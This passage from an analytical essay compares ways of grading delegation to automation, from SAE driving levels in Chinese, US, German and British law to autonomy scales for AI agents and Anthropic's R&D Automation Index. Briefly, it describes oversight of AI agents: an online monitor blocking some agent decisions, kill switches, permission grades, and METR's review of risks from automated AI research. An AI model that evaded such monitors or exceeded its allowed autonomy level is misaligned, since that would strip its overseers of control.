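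"Nominal" seems too strong a word for the definitions themselves. Under the same conditions, a feature at level 2, 3 or 4 does everything that a feature one level below does, and something more. In the same edition, SAE International writes of "a step-wise progression through the levels". A law that applies to "level 3 and above" relies on that progression only as a ranking of how much of the driving the feature does. It does not require level 4 to be safer than level 3, or the steps between levels to be equal.

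A legislator who borrows the levels also has to decide which edition to follow, because a statute that says only "level 3" could change its meaning when the standard is revised, without a vote in any parliament. Before 2021, a vehicle built only for driverless use had to be at level 4 or 5. The 2021 edition also allows level 3 if someone is ready to take over remotely. SAE publishes the standard jointly with ISO, the international standards organisation. A revision of the ISO version began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

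### Where duties begin

In 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued two mandatory standards divided by automation level, one for level 2 systems and one for levels 3 and 4. The level 2 standard takes effect in January 2027, according to City News Service, and the other on 1 July 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

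The requirements differ by level because the driver's job changes. At levels 3 and 4, the system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver and be able to bring the car to a safe state in specified situations. Manufacturers have to test it in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The ministry then checks the firm's capabilities, reviews its argument that the system is safe, and runs confirmatory tests. Global Times also reports that an earlier 2024 version was only a recommendation and the new standard does not cover automated parking.

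Liability also changes at level 3. According to City News Service, carmakers often avoided blame in the past by arguing that their feature was only an assistant and that the driver had failed to pay attention. Under the new standards, they will bear some of the legal responsibility at levels 3 and 4. In October 2025, a car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down lorry on an expressway in Jiangxi Province and killed a family of three, after the driver had taken his hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Investigators mainly blamed the driver for being distracted and relying too much on the system. If a level 3 system had been in use, the first question would have been why the car failed to detect a lorry in its lane.

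The United States uses the levels to decide which crashes a company must report. Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving level 2 features or automated driving systems, SAE's term for levels 3 to 5. A crash can qualify if the feature was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a feature switching itself off just before the crash does not exempt the company from reporting. As amended in June 2025, the order covers some minor crashes of automated driving systems that it does not cover at level 2. A car using only adaptive cruise control is at level 1 and falls outside the order.

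German law makes similar distinctions without using SAE's numbers. Under a 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, a person using a "highly" or "fully" automated driving function may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals or when circumstances make the need obvious. This closely resembles level 3. A 2021 amendment allows vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas, which resembles level 4. It requires a human technical supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely.

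In 2020, the United Nations adopted its first rule for level 3 cars, UN Regulation No. 157, which countries can use when they approve new models. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. It does not cover systems that the driver must supervise, even if they steer well.

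Britain wrote its own test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which treats a vehicle as self-driving if its maker designed a feature to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment, not a person, controls the vehicle, and that nobody is watching the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The second condition roughly matches the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Before authorising a vehicle, the government must also be satisfied that it can do what its maker claims. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

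The British test avoids a weakness of SAE's scale when used in law. A level that nobody can measure is hard to enforce, and a manufacturer that assigns its own levels might choose a lower one to escape the duties of a higher one. A regulator that tests capability has its own evidence of what the vehicle can do. However, someone must test each model and defend the results against companies that disagree.

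Britain and Germany also treat the person in the driving seat differently. In Germany, someone who switches on a highly automated function remains the driver in law, even while the car steers itself. In Britain, that person becomes a "user-in-charge", whom the courts generally cannot convict for the way the car drives itself. The firm that obtained the authorisation is responsible for that instead, while the user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and taking over when it signals. These laws support SAE International's description of its levels as technical and not legal, because the same division of work can lead to different legal duties, which each parliament has to choose.

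### A tax that starts at a level

A level can also trigger a tax. Suppose a state charges one cent for every mile that a car drives at level 4 or 5. A driverless taxi that covers 60,000 miles in a year would owe $600, while a car that covers the same distance at level 2 would owe nothing.

Tennessee's legislature passed a charge of this kind in 2016, at one cent a mile for autonomous vehicles with two axles and 2.6 cents for those with more. The state rewrote much of its law on automated vehicles in 2017, so these rates may no longer apply.

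Under such a tax, the level determines only whether the tax applies, and the number of miles determines the amount. The weighted delegation quantity combines these two roles. Miles form a ratio scale, so the state can tax them directly without deciding whether level 4 is worth twice as much as level 2. However, the tax treats every mile alike, whether the car is alone on a motorway or passing a school at the end of the school day.

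Most delegated decisions have no natural unit like the mile. A tax on every loan that software approves on its own would still need a rule for what counts as one loan decision.

### What a threshold leaves out

The obvious objection to a threshold is that it leaves out all the delegation below it. Global Times, citing ministry figures, reports that the share of passenger vehicles with level 2 systems in China has reached 70.5 per cent. Those systems steer, accelerate and brake for millions of people. Under a rule that begins at level 3, none of this would count as delegation, even if level 2 systems came to do nearly all the routine steering in the country.

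Defenders of thresholds can reply that such a rule is meant to settle who is responsible, which does not require weights. After a crash, a court has to decide whether the driver, the manufacturer or both are responsible. It needs to know whether the driver was supposed to be watching the road, and a finding that 46 per cent of the driving had been delegated would not help. The line between levels 2 and 3 settles in advance whether the driver had to watch, so drivers know what they must do, insurers know whom to pursue, and manufacturers know which risks they are taking on.

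It also helps that courts can often check whether a person or the system was driving. Cui Dongshu, secretary-general of the China Passenger Car Association, told City News Service that a car's data can show this within seconds. A regulator that wanted to know how much of the driving the system had done on a trip would have to define "how much" before looking for data.

A law can also have more than one threshold. China's rules treat level 2 separately from levels 3 and 4, and American crash reporting does much the same. This answers part of the objection, because delegation below level 3 now brings some duties with it. Still, two or three thresholds only sort systems into groups; they don't measure the amount of delegation. A regulator can tell that more cars have moved into a higher group, but if some cars move up while others move down, the regulator can't tell whether total delegation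 has risen unless somebody decides how many moves of one kind offset a move of the other.

The reply is therefore strong for liability, licensing and safety testing, which make up most of what road law uses the levels for. It is much weaker for a cap on total delegation. If a government tried to slow the handover of decisions to machines by capping the number of systems above a certain level, companies could still delegate as much as they liked just below it.

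### The trouble with level 3

If thresholds are valuable because they settle who is responsible, the most important threshold must have a sound definition. That threshold is level 3, where the person may stop watching the road. SAE named it "conditional driving automation". Sheridan, who helped draw up the original ten levels, criticized SAE's definition with the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition, and analyses of options for improvement* (2019).

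Under SAE's definition, the system does all the driving and asks the driver to take over when it can't continue. Inagaki and Sheridan's main objection is that the definition assumes the driver will respond appropriately. They ask what happens if the driver responds too late or not at all, and they examine ways of changing the definition so that the automation would have to act in such a case.

The 2021 edition, which came out after their critique, keeps the expectation. SAE International writes that a level 3 system can continue driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. The person, who may have been reading until then, has to look up, understand the traffic and either drive on or stop safely. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres every second. Some faults may come without a request. If part of the suspension breaks, the person is supposed to feel it and take over.

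If the person does not respond, the car may use what the edition calls a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on. A level 3 car may have such a strategy but does not need one to qualify for its level, and SAE International places these strategies outside the scope of the scale. Two cars can therefore both be at level 3 even if only one would stop by itself, a difference that could matter enormously to a driver who has fainted.

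SAE International can fairly answer that it wrote a set of definitions, not a safety standard, as it emphasises in the 2026 edition. Regulators are responsible for requiring whatever the definitions leave open, and the United Nations did so. Under Regulation No. 157, a car whose driver ignores the request to take over must begin a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. The rule deals with much of what worried Inagaki and Sheridan, but it adds a duty that is not in the definition of level 3. A government that wrote only "level 3" into its law would not get that protection.

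Even with the extra duty, the driver's part at level 3 remains awkward. Involving the driver more, as Kaber wanted, would take away much of the reason for buying the feature. Removing level 3 would leave manufacturers to choose between a car that needs constant supervision and one that can always reach safety without help. Britain keeps the role but makes the authorised firm responsible for the driving until the user has had time to take over. This protects a driver from prosecution for what the car did while she was reading, but she still needs just as long to understand the road when the alert sounds.

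## The case for autonomy levels for AI agents

The driving levels all describe one task, whereas the same AI agent might compare hotel prices and then rewrite a company's payroll software. Researchers have modeled graded scales for agents on the driving levels, but these scales mostly measure how much the agent does without a person.

Proponents of autonomy levels mainly argue that rules need to distinguish between agents with different degrees of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that an agent following a preset workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need much stricter checks. Without levels, a regulator might apply one standard to both, which would restrict harmless agents too much or dangerous ones too little.

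The word "agent" doesn't distinguish between AI systems clearly enough. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI describes systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. If a law applied simply to "AI agents", firms could keep disputing which products it covered.

### What each scale grades

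Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an early scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The scale's six levels of autonomy run from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent acting on its own. The scale predates most of today's agents, but later work still draws on it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) describes autonomy in this scheme as a central axis of both capability and risk.

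Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without outside direction or control. They grade an agent on its autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. The four grades form a profile of the agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile systems as different as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo's driverless taxi.

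*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Its levels grade this design decision rather than what the agent is capable of, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil grade how much autonomy an organisation permits an AI agent. They call this grade the Allowed Autonomy Level.

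| Scale | What a level grades | Lowest level | What the scheme treats separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | How far the AI works on its own | No AI | How well and how broadly the AI performs |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Capacity to act without outside direction | The system acts only as the person or group it serves dictates | Efficacy, complexity of goals, generality |
| Feng and colleagues | How far developers designed the agent to work without its user | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | Capability and the range of available actions |
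| Zheng and colleagues | How much the organisation permits | A person calls the agent for one bounded task | Technical capability |

One agent can have several levels of autonomy at once. Suppose a bank buys an agent that could process a whole loan alone. Its developer designed it to ask before sending a contract, and the bank only lets it suggest offers. The agent's level is high for capacity, lower for design and lowest for permission. A regulator measuring delegation would care most about what the bank permits and what the agent actually did, because the bank has not delegated loan decisions just by having an agent that could make them.

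### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, its tools and the computer also stay the same, so only the design changes between levels.

At level 1, the user is an operator. She decides to read reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button and completes her code as she types, but it takes no action that she hasn't requested or approved.

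At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it. She might give the agent the reports to read and keep the data analysis for herself, and she can take over the agent's part at any time, for example if it starts citing papers that don't exist. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at this level, although "operator" is their term for the user's role at level 1.

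At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for her knowledge and preferences along the way. She can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but she may not be able to edit its output or take over.

At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent turns to her only in specified risky situations. At level 5 she is an observer, who can watch the agent and shut it down in an emergency.

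These names are easy to confuse with those in Morris and colleagues' scale, where the consultant is the AI, which helps when a person calls on it. In Feng's scale, the consultant is the user, who advises while the agent does most of the work. A rule for "consultant-level" agents would have to specify the scale, just as a rule for "level 7" would.

An agent can have a high autonomy level even when little is at stake. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. A regulator that counted actions by level alone would treat thousands of unsupervised calculations as a large amount of delegation.

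A more serious difficulty for a regulator is that the user may be another AI system. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialised medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. If the chatbot directs every step, the medical agent is at level 1, even though no person takes part in its work. A rule meant to preserve human control would have to grade the whole chain, treating the person as its user.

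### Certificates for agents

SAE International leaves carmakers to assign their own levels, but Feng and colleagues propose that a third-party body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers of AI agents, so that other developers and agents can find out how an agent behaves. They expect certificates to help people assess risk, design safety frameworks, and build multi-agent systems.

For example, a travel company's agent might send bookings to a hotel's agent. If the hotel's agent were certified at level 4, the travel company would know that the agent confirms ordinary bookings without asking anyone, and could insist on speaking to a person about expensive ones.

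The value of a certificate depends on the test behind it, and most current tests measure capability, because they leave an agent alone with a task and score the result. Feng and colleagues suggest tests in which a user works with the agent, which would show more about how it behaves around people. The certifying body would have to develop much of the testing itself, because Lassiter and Bent found no standard set of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics. It would also need a rule for customers who change an agent's settings after certification, for instance by telling it to stop asking for approval.

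### Why permission needs its own scale

A loan officer may know how to approve a $500,000 loan and still need her manager's signature. Zheng and colleagues argue that most scales for AI hide this gap between ability and authority by combining the two in one progression.

They give each agent two grades. The Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, describes what it can do, from recognising patterns to running an entire operation. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, describes what the organisation lets it do:

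- At A1, the agent carries out a bounded task when a person calls it.
- At A2, it gives advice and people do the acting.
- At A3, it carries out a workflow under supervision. Each action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it or some other safeguard.
- At A4, people set the goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps, even irreversible ones.
- At A5, people set policies, and the agent decides and acts within them.

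An agent's capability level limits its autonomy level, so if a reviewer rates an agent C4, the company can allow it A4 at most. The reviewer then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, tries the next level down. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the application.

An agent's allowed level depends heavily on whether people can undo its mistakes. A coding agent that saves its changes to a version-control system may qualify for A3, because engineers can restore the old code. Zheng and colleagues do not consider an agent's actions reversible if it sends commands to a chemical plant. They expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3. They also describe a data engineering agent whose allowed level is below its capability.

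Grading permission separately from capability also prevents a software update from widening an agent's authority without anyone choosing to do so. The company can install a better model and leave the agent at A2, because the grade measures delegation and the company has not delegated anything more.

The allowed level has weaknesses as a public measure, though. Each firm assigns the level itself, partly according to how much accountability it will accept, so two firms could grade the same use of the same agent differently. The order of the lowest levels is also debatable. An agent at A1 carries out small tasks on command, while one at A2 only advises. Zheng and colleagues rank the adviser higher because it influences decisions, but a regulator who cares about machines taking action might reverse the two.

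### From a level to a risk tier

The ARC framework, published by Liu and colleagues in July 2026, uses Feng's levels as one input in rating an agent as low, medium or high risk. Each tier has its own controls. A low-risk agent needs basic controls such as documentation and audit logs. Controls for medium risk include a kill switch and closer monitoring, and those for high risk include validation by a third party.

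The person assessing the agent selects its level on Feng's scale. Levels 1 and 2 point to low risk, levels 3 and 4 to medium, and level 5 to high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how sensitive its data is, how many people a failure could harm, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Three rules then decide the tier:

- The tier is high if any dimension scores 3 or the agent is at level 5.
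- It is medium if the highest score is 2 or the average score is at least 1.5. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline agent from low to medium.
- It is low if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

Liu and colleagues include the average to help separate low from medium risk, but under these rules it never changes the result. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out the low tier, so the highest score alone separates the two tiers. This suits their aim of not letting an average hide a serious danger, and it means they don't have to decide how to weigh one dimension against another.

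The same feature makes the tier a poor measure of delegation. Suppose a bank's agent suggests loan offers and an officer makes every decision. The agent scores 1 for autonomy, but it is in the high tier because it reads customers' credit records, and regulated data scores 3. If the bank later lets it approve loans and send contracts by itself, it stays in the high tier. ARC can help the bank decide which controls the agent needs, but a regulator tracking delegation would have to record the autonomy level separately.

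### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a graded measure of the work it had already delegated in research and development (R&D) on its own AI models. Anthropic took the scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI considered its tasks too vague for tracking AI research. For example, one task for computer researchers is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI therefore listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge, and grouped them into six categories. It rated each task from 0 to 5, and Anthropic calls the same steps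 AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | How people and AI divide the task |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts, while a person does most of the driving and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
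| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI completes the task with little or no human involvement |

"Leads" has a weaker meaning here than it might in an office, where the person leading a project usually decides what the others do. An engineer might ask Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. If Claude searches the logs, tests several explanations and writes a fix, and the engineer redirects it once and approves the result, the task is at AL4. If she chooses each explanation to test and assembles the fix from pieces that Claude writes, the task is at AL3.

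Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Humans supervised all of that 26 per cent, as AL4 requires. Raj adds in *AI is now building AI* that more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5.

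The share of work above a given level can be calculated without a table of weights, but it depends on the level chosen, as with the bank's loans. Here it could be more than 90 per cent, 26 per cent or zero. Readers can also mistake overlapping shares for separate ones. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude leads 26 per cent of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90 per cent, but the larger share includes the smaller.

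The unit of work matters just as much. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. An online monitor checked the agents' actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. People could hardly have approved a billion decisions one by one. If a regulator counted each decision, nearly all of Anthropic's R&D decisions would appear automated, although no area of work is fully autonomous according to the index. The same problem arises on a much smaller scale at the bank, where the work can be counted as one loan or five decisions.

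### What outsiders have found

On 17 October, a month after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) still gave the August figure. It reported the investor Ben Horowitz's view that four conditions for models to build improved successors remain unmet. His view doesn't contradict the index, since Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can build its own successor.

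METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provided fuller outside evidence in November with its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark results had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

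These findings are broadly consistent with the index, which shows heavy use without full autonomy, but they do not confirm the 26 per cent figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant. Some of that work may be at AL3, so a regulator worried about the pace of AI development could miss part of the cause by counting only the work that Claude leads.

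Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The 12 refers to individual output and the 1.9 to the whole company's progress, but the gap between them is still a reason for caution about self-reports. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. An advantage of rating work records is that it doesn't rely on how productive people feel.

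Outsiders still can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

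Reviewers with access also have to use judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Using the index across firms

Business Today reports that Anthropic wants other AI companies to publish comparable figures but acknowledges that no standard method exists. A regulator would probably have to make reporting compulsory. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data consists mainly of capability benchmarks,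 which may not reflect how much firms automate in practice. These gaps in the evidence are a good reason to want something like the index, provided every firm computes it the same way.

All firms would need to use the same list of tasks and the same unit, whether hours, spending or completed tasks. They would also need a rule for changes in the mix of work. Suppose a laboratory completes 100 tasks a month, 20 of them led by AI, and then adds ten experiments, all led by AI. AI's share rises from 20 to 27 per cent (30 out of 110), although people have handed over none of their existing work. A regulator could distinguish handovers of existing work from changes in the mix by also tracking a fixed set of tasks, as statisticians measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods.

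The ratings would need independent checks. Using a model as the rater makes large surveys practical, and Anthropic (2026) already asks Claude to assess how much autonomy users give it in anonymised conversations. But a rival laboratory would have good reason to object if Claude graded its staff, and two laboratories using different models might get different ratings for identical work. The regulator could ask trained raters to assess a random sample from every firm, and could publish how often they agree with the model.

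Work records can also mislead even a careful rater. Software usually leaves a detailed log, while an engineer may settle the direction of a project in a conversation that nobody writes down. A firm whose staff make more of their decisions in conversation could therefore look more automated than it is. Raters would have to interview some of the people involved, which takes time and requires access. Anthropic plans to give embedded third-party evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. Comparing firms would require similar access at each one.

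A tax or cap would give firms a reason to report lower levels. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 depends on whether AI does "large chunks" of a task or "most" of it, and whether human direction is close or general. A firm could easily argue for AL3 in doubtful cases. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and hopes others will find better methods. A regulator would need a stricter test, such as whether a person chose the next step at any point between the request and the finished result.

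Even a good list of tasks would go out of date. Epoch AI notes that AI systems may not need to do some tasks that humans do, such as writing a memo to summarise results, and may do research in ways that don't resemble current human work. The regulator would have to revise the list, and each revision could change the share even if the firms had changed nothing. Rating one year's work under both the old and new lists would show how much of the change came from the revision.

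## The case for replacing levels with other measures

Revising the task list every few years would keep an index like Anthropic's up to date, but some researchers argue that no scale of levels can describe automation well, because automation does not divide a fixed body of work between people and machines. Most of these critics study or build systems for aircraft, power stations, robots or the armed forces. Much of their case concerns how to design such systems, and a regulator could accept that part and still use levels to measure delegation, but other objections apply to measurement too.

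### What designers could not use

At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, described Sheridan and Verplank's levels and Endsley and Kaber's to engineers who automate oil drilling. A technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing the idea of levels for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone at the workshop found it useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning report that Jamieson, who was there, was surprised and asked whether he had understood correctly. Chapman replied that the engineers considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

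One workshop is weak evidence, though several airlines also gave up rigid levels after trying them. Work on highly automated nuclear plants suggests why designers lose interest in levels. Jamieson and his colleagues had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic devices or with one program that coordinates them, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on these questions in the research on levels, because a plant could be at level 5 under any of these arrangements.

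The US Defense Science Board, which gives independent advice to the Secretary of Defense, reached a similar verdict for the armed forces in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Several organisations had told its task force how levels of autonomy could guide new designs. The task force, made up of retired senior officers, technologists and academics, unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating them.

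The board objected most to using the levels as a roadmap, in which engineers build a level 4 vehicle, then a level 5 one, and so on. A higher level is not necessarily harder to build, as driverless airport shuttles show.

A regulator can accept all these criticisms and still use levels. A government can tax cars by engine size even though engine size is of little help in designing an engine. Likewise, levels could be useless for designing a drilling rig and still measure how much of the drilling the machine decides.

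### Objections that also apply to measurement

The idea of dividing work between people and machines is older than levels of automation. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared what each does better. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that such comparisons later became known as MABA-MABA lists, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A designer could use such a list to give each task to whichever was better at it.

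Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that no method of this kind can work, because "the real effects of automation are qualitative". Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted researchers to ask how people and machines can get along together, rather than who does what.

Suppose the loan officer's bank moves from software that suggests an offer (level 4) to software that sends the offer at five o'clock unless she stops it (level 6). The only task that moves from her to the software is sending the offer, but the rest of her work changes too. She used to read one file at a time and work out whether the offer suited the customer. Now she scans a queue of forty offers before five and tries to guess which ones are wrong. She has to know what kinds of mistake the software tends to make, which was less important when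 she read every file. She also gets less practice at judging an application from scratch.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) call the belief that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest the "substitution myth". If automation creates new decisions, such as which offers in the queue to open, the weighted delegation quantity, D, is based on different work before and after the change. D can still record that software now acts where it used to suggest, but it is much harder to defend as a percentage of the decisions humans originally made.

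In a passage that Bradshaw and colleagues quote, the Defense Science Board raises another problem for measurement, which is that people wrongly assume a vehicle operates at a single level. A military mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the division of work between people and machines can differ from one function to another and change during the mission. For example, a drone might hold its course by itself while a person steers the camera and software marks possible vehicles in the picture. If the radio link fails, the drone might also choose its own route home. A single level would misdescribe most of what this drone does.

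The board instead recommended a framework with three facets. The first, which *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) lists as the "cognitive echelon", concerns the scope of control. Handing over the steering of one aircraft, for instance, differs from handing over the plan for a whole group.

The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues partly answer the board's objection, because they allow different functions within one system to have different levels. A regulator would still need to grade each function separately and know how long each one spent at each setting. This is feasible for software that keeps detailed logs, but it produces a long table rather than a single level.

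Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than NASA let them do. A mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. People can also give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. The distinction counts against a single scale of autonomy more than against grading itself, since ExxonMobil's scheme grades capability and permission separately.

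Their point about context is harder to accommodate, because a machine's autonomy depends on its task and surroundings as well as on the machine itself. A thermostat can keep a living room at 20 degrees without help, but the same device would fail as an outdoor sensor in an Antarctic winter. A regulator would therefore have to grade each use of a machine, which multiplies the work, and a grade for loan software in one bank might not hold in another.

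Jamieson and Skraaning make the most sweeping objection. They doubt Kaber's finer descriptions because such models predicted little in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. They quote the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan, who remarked in 1963 that a field that stays stuck despite hard work probably has "faulty concepts" rather than too few facts. They also cite a 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed large amounts of data on human performance, fitted to each new design. Nobody had such data then, and Jamieson and Skraaning think they are still largely missing.

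A government that taxes or caps delegation presumably does so because it expects some harm from it, such as accidents or a loss of human control. If the levels have no regular connection with that harm, the tax would fall on the wrong systems even if every firm reported its levels honestly. A measure of delegation may not need to predict anything if the government only wants to know how many decisions software makes.

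*Unsafe At Any Level*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by researchers in aviation and military automation, applies the criticism to road law. It mainly criticizes level 2, where it calls the driver's role "leftover allocation" because the driver is left with the tasks that engineers could not automate. Nobody checked whether a person can do those tasks in combination. Researchers have known since the 1950s that people are bad at monitoring for long periods, yet carmakers blame the driver when the monitoring fails.

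SAE International's defence that it wrote definitions, not a safety standard, does not help a government that relies on the scale. A rule could record a level 2 car as "supervised" and so treat the driver as having real control, when the record establishes only that she was given the duty to supervise.

### High automation with high human control

A single scale of levels implies that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this trade-off. He puts human control and automation on separate axes, so a system can be high on both.

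| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Shneiderman's usual goal, especially for complex and poorly understood tasks |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

A surgical robot can have both high automation and high human control. It helps the surgeon make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places, giving her finer control than she would have by hand. Shneiderman does not want every system to combine the two. An airbag has to open before anyone could approve it, and people ride bicycles partly for the pleasure of doing it themselves.

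He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the software on Boeing's 737 MAX that contributed to two fatal crashes. It relied on a single sensor, the manual did not mention it, and the pilots were not trained to override it. Excessive human control is also dangerous, so pilots can use a jet engine's reverse thrusters only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

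A defender of levels could avoid the two axes by dividing the task finely enough, which works for an automatic camera but less well for MCAS. The camera sets the focus and exposure, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when, so one could describe this as a high level of automation for focusing and none for choosing the subject. With MCAS, the important factor was whether the pilots knew that the software existed and how to turn it off, and this could differ between two aircraft with identical automation.

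A regulator who wants to record both automation and lost control would have to record them separately, because a weight based on the level of automation does not measure lost control. Shneiderman gives no units for his automation and control axes, though, so his framework helps to describe a system but does not measure how much control its user has.

### Mapping how people and machines depend on each other

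Other critics would replace levels with a detailed map of a joint task. In *Tomorrow's Human–Machine Design Tools* (2018), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich describe interdependence analysis, a method for drawing such a map. The method grew out of an objection Johnson and colleagues raised in 2011, that levels leave out how people and machines rely on each other while they work.

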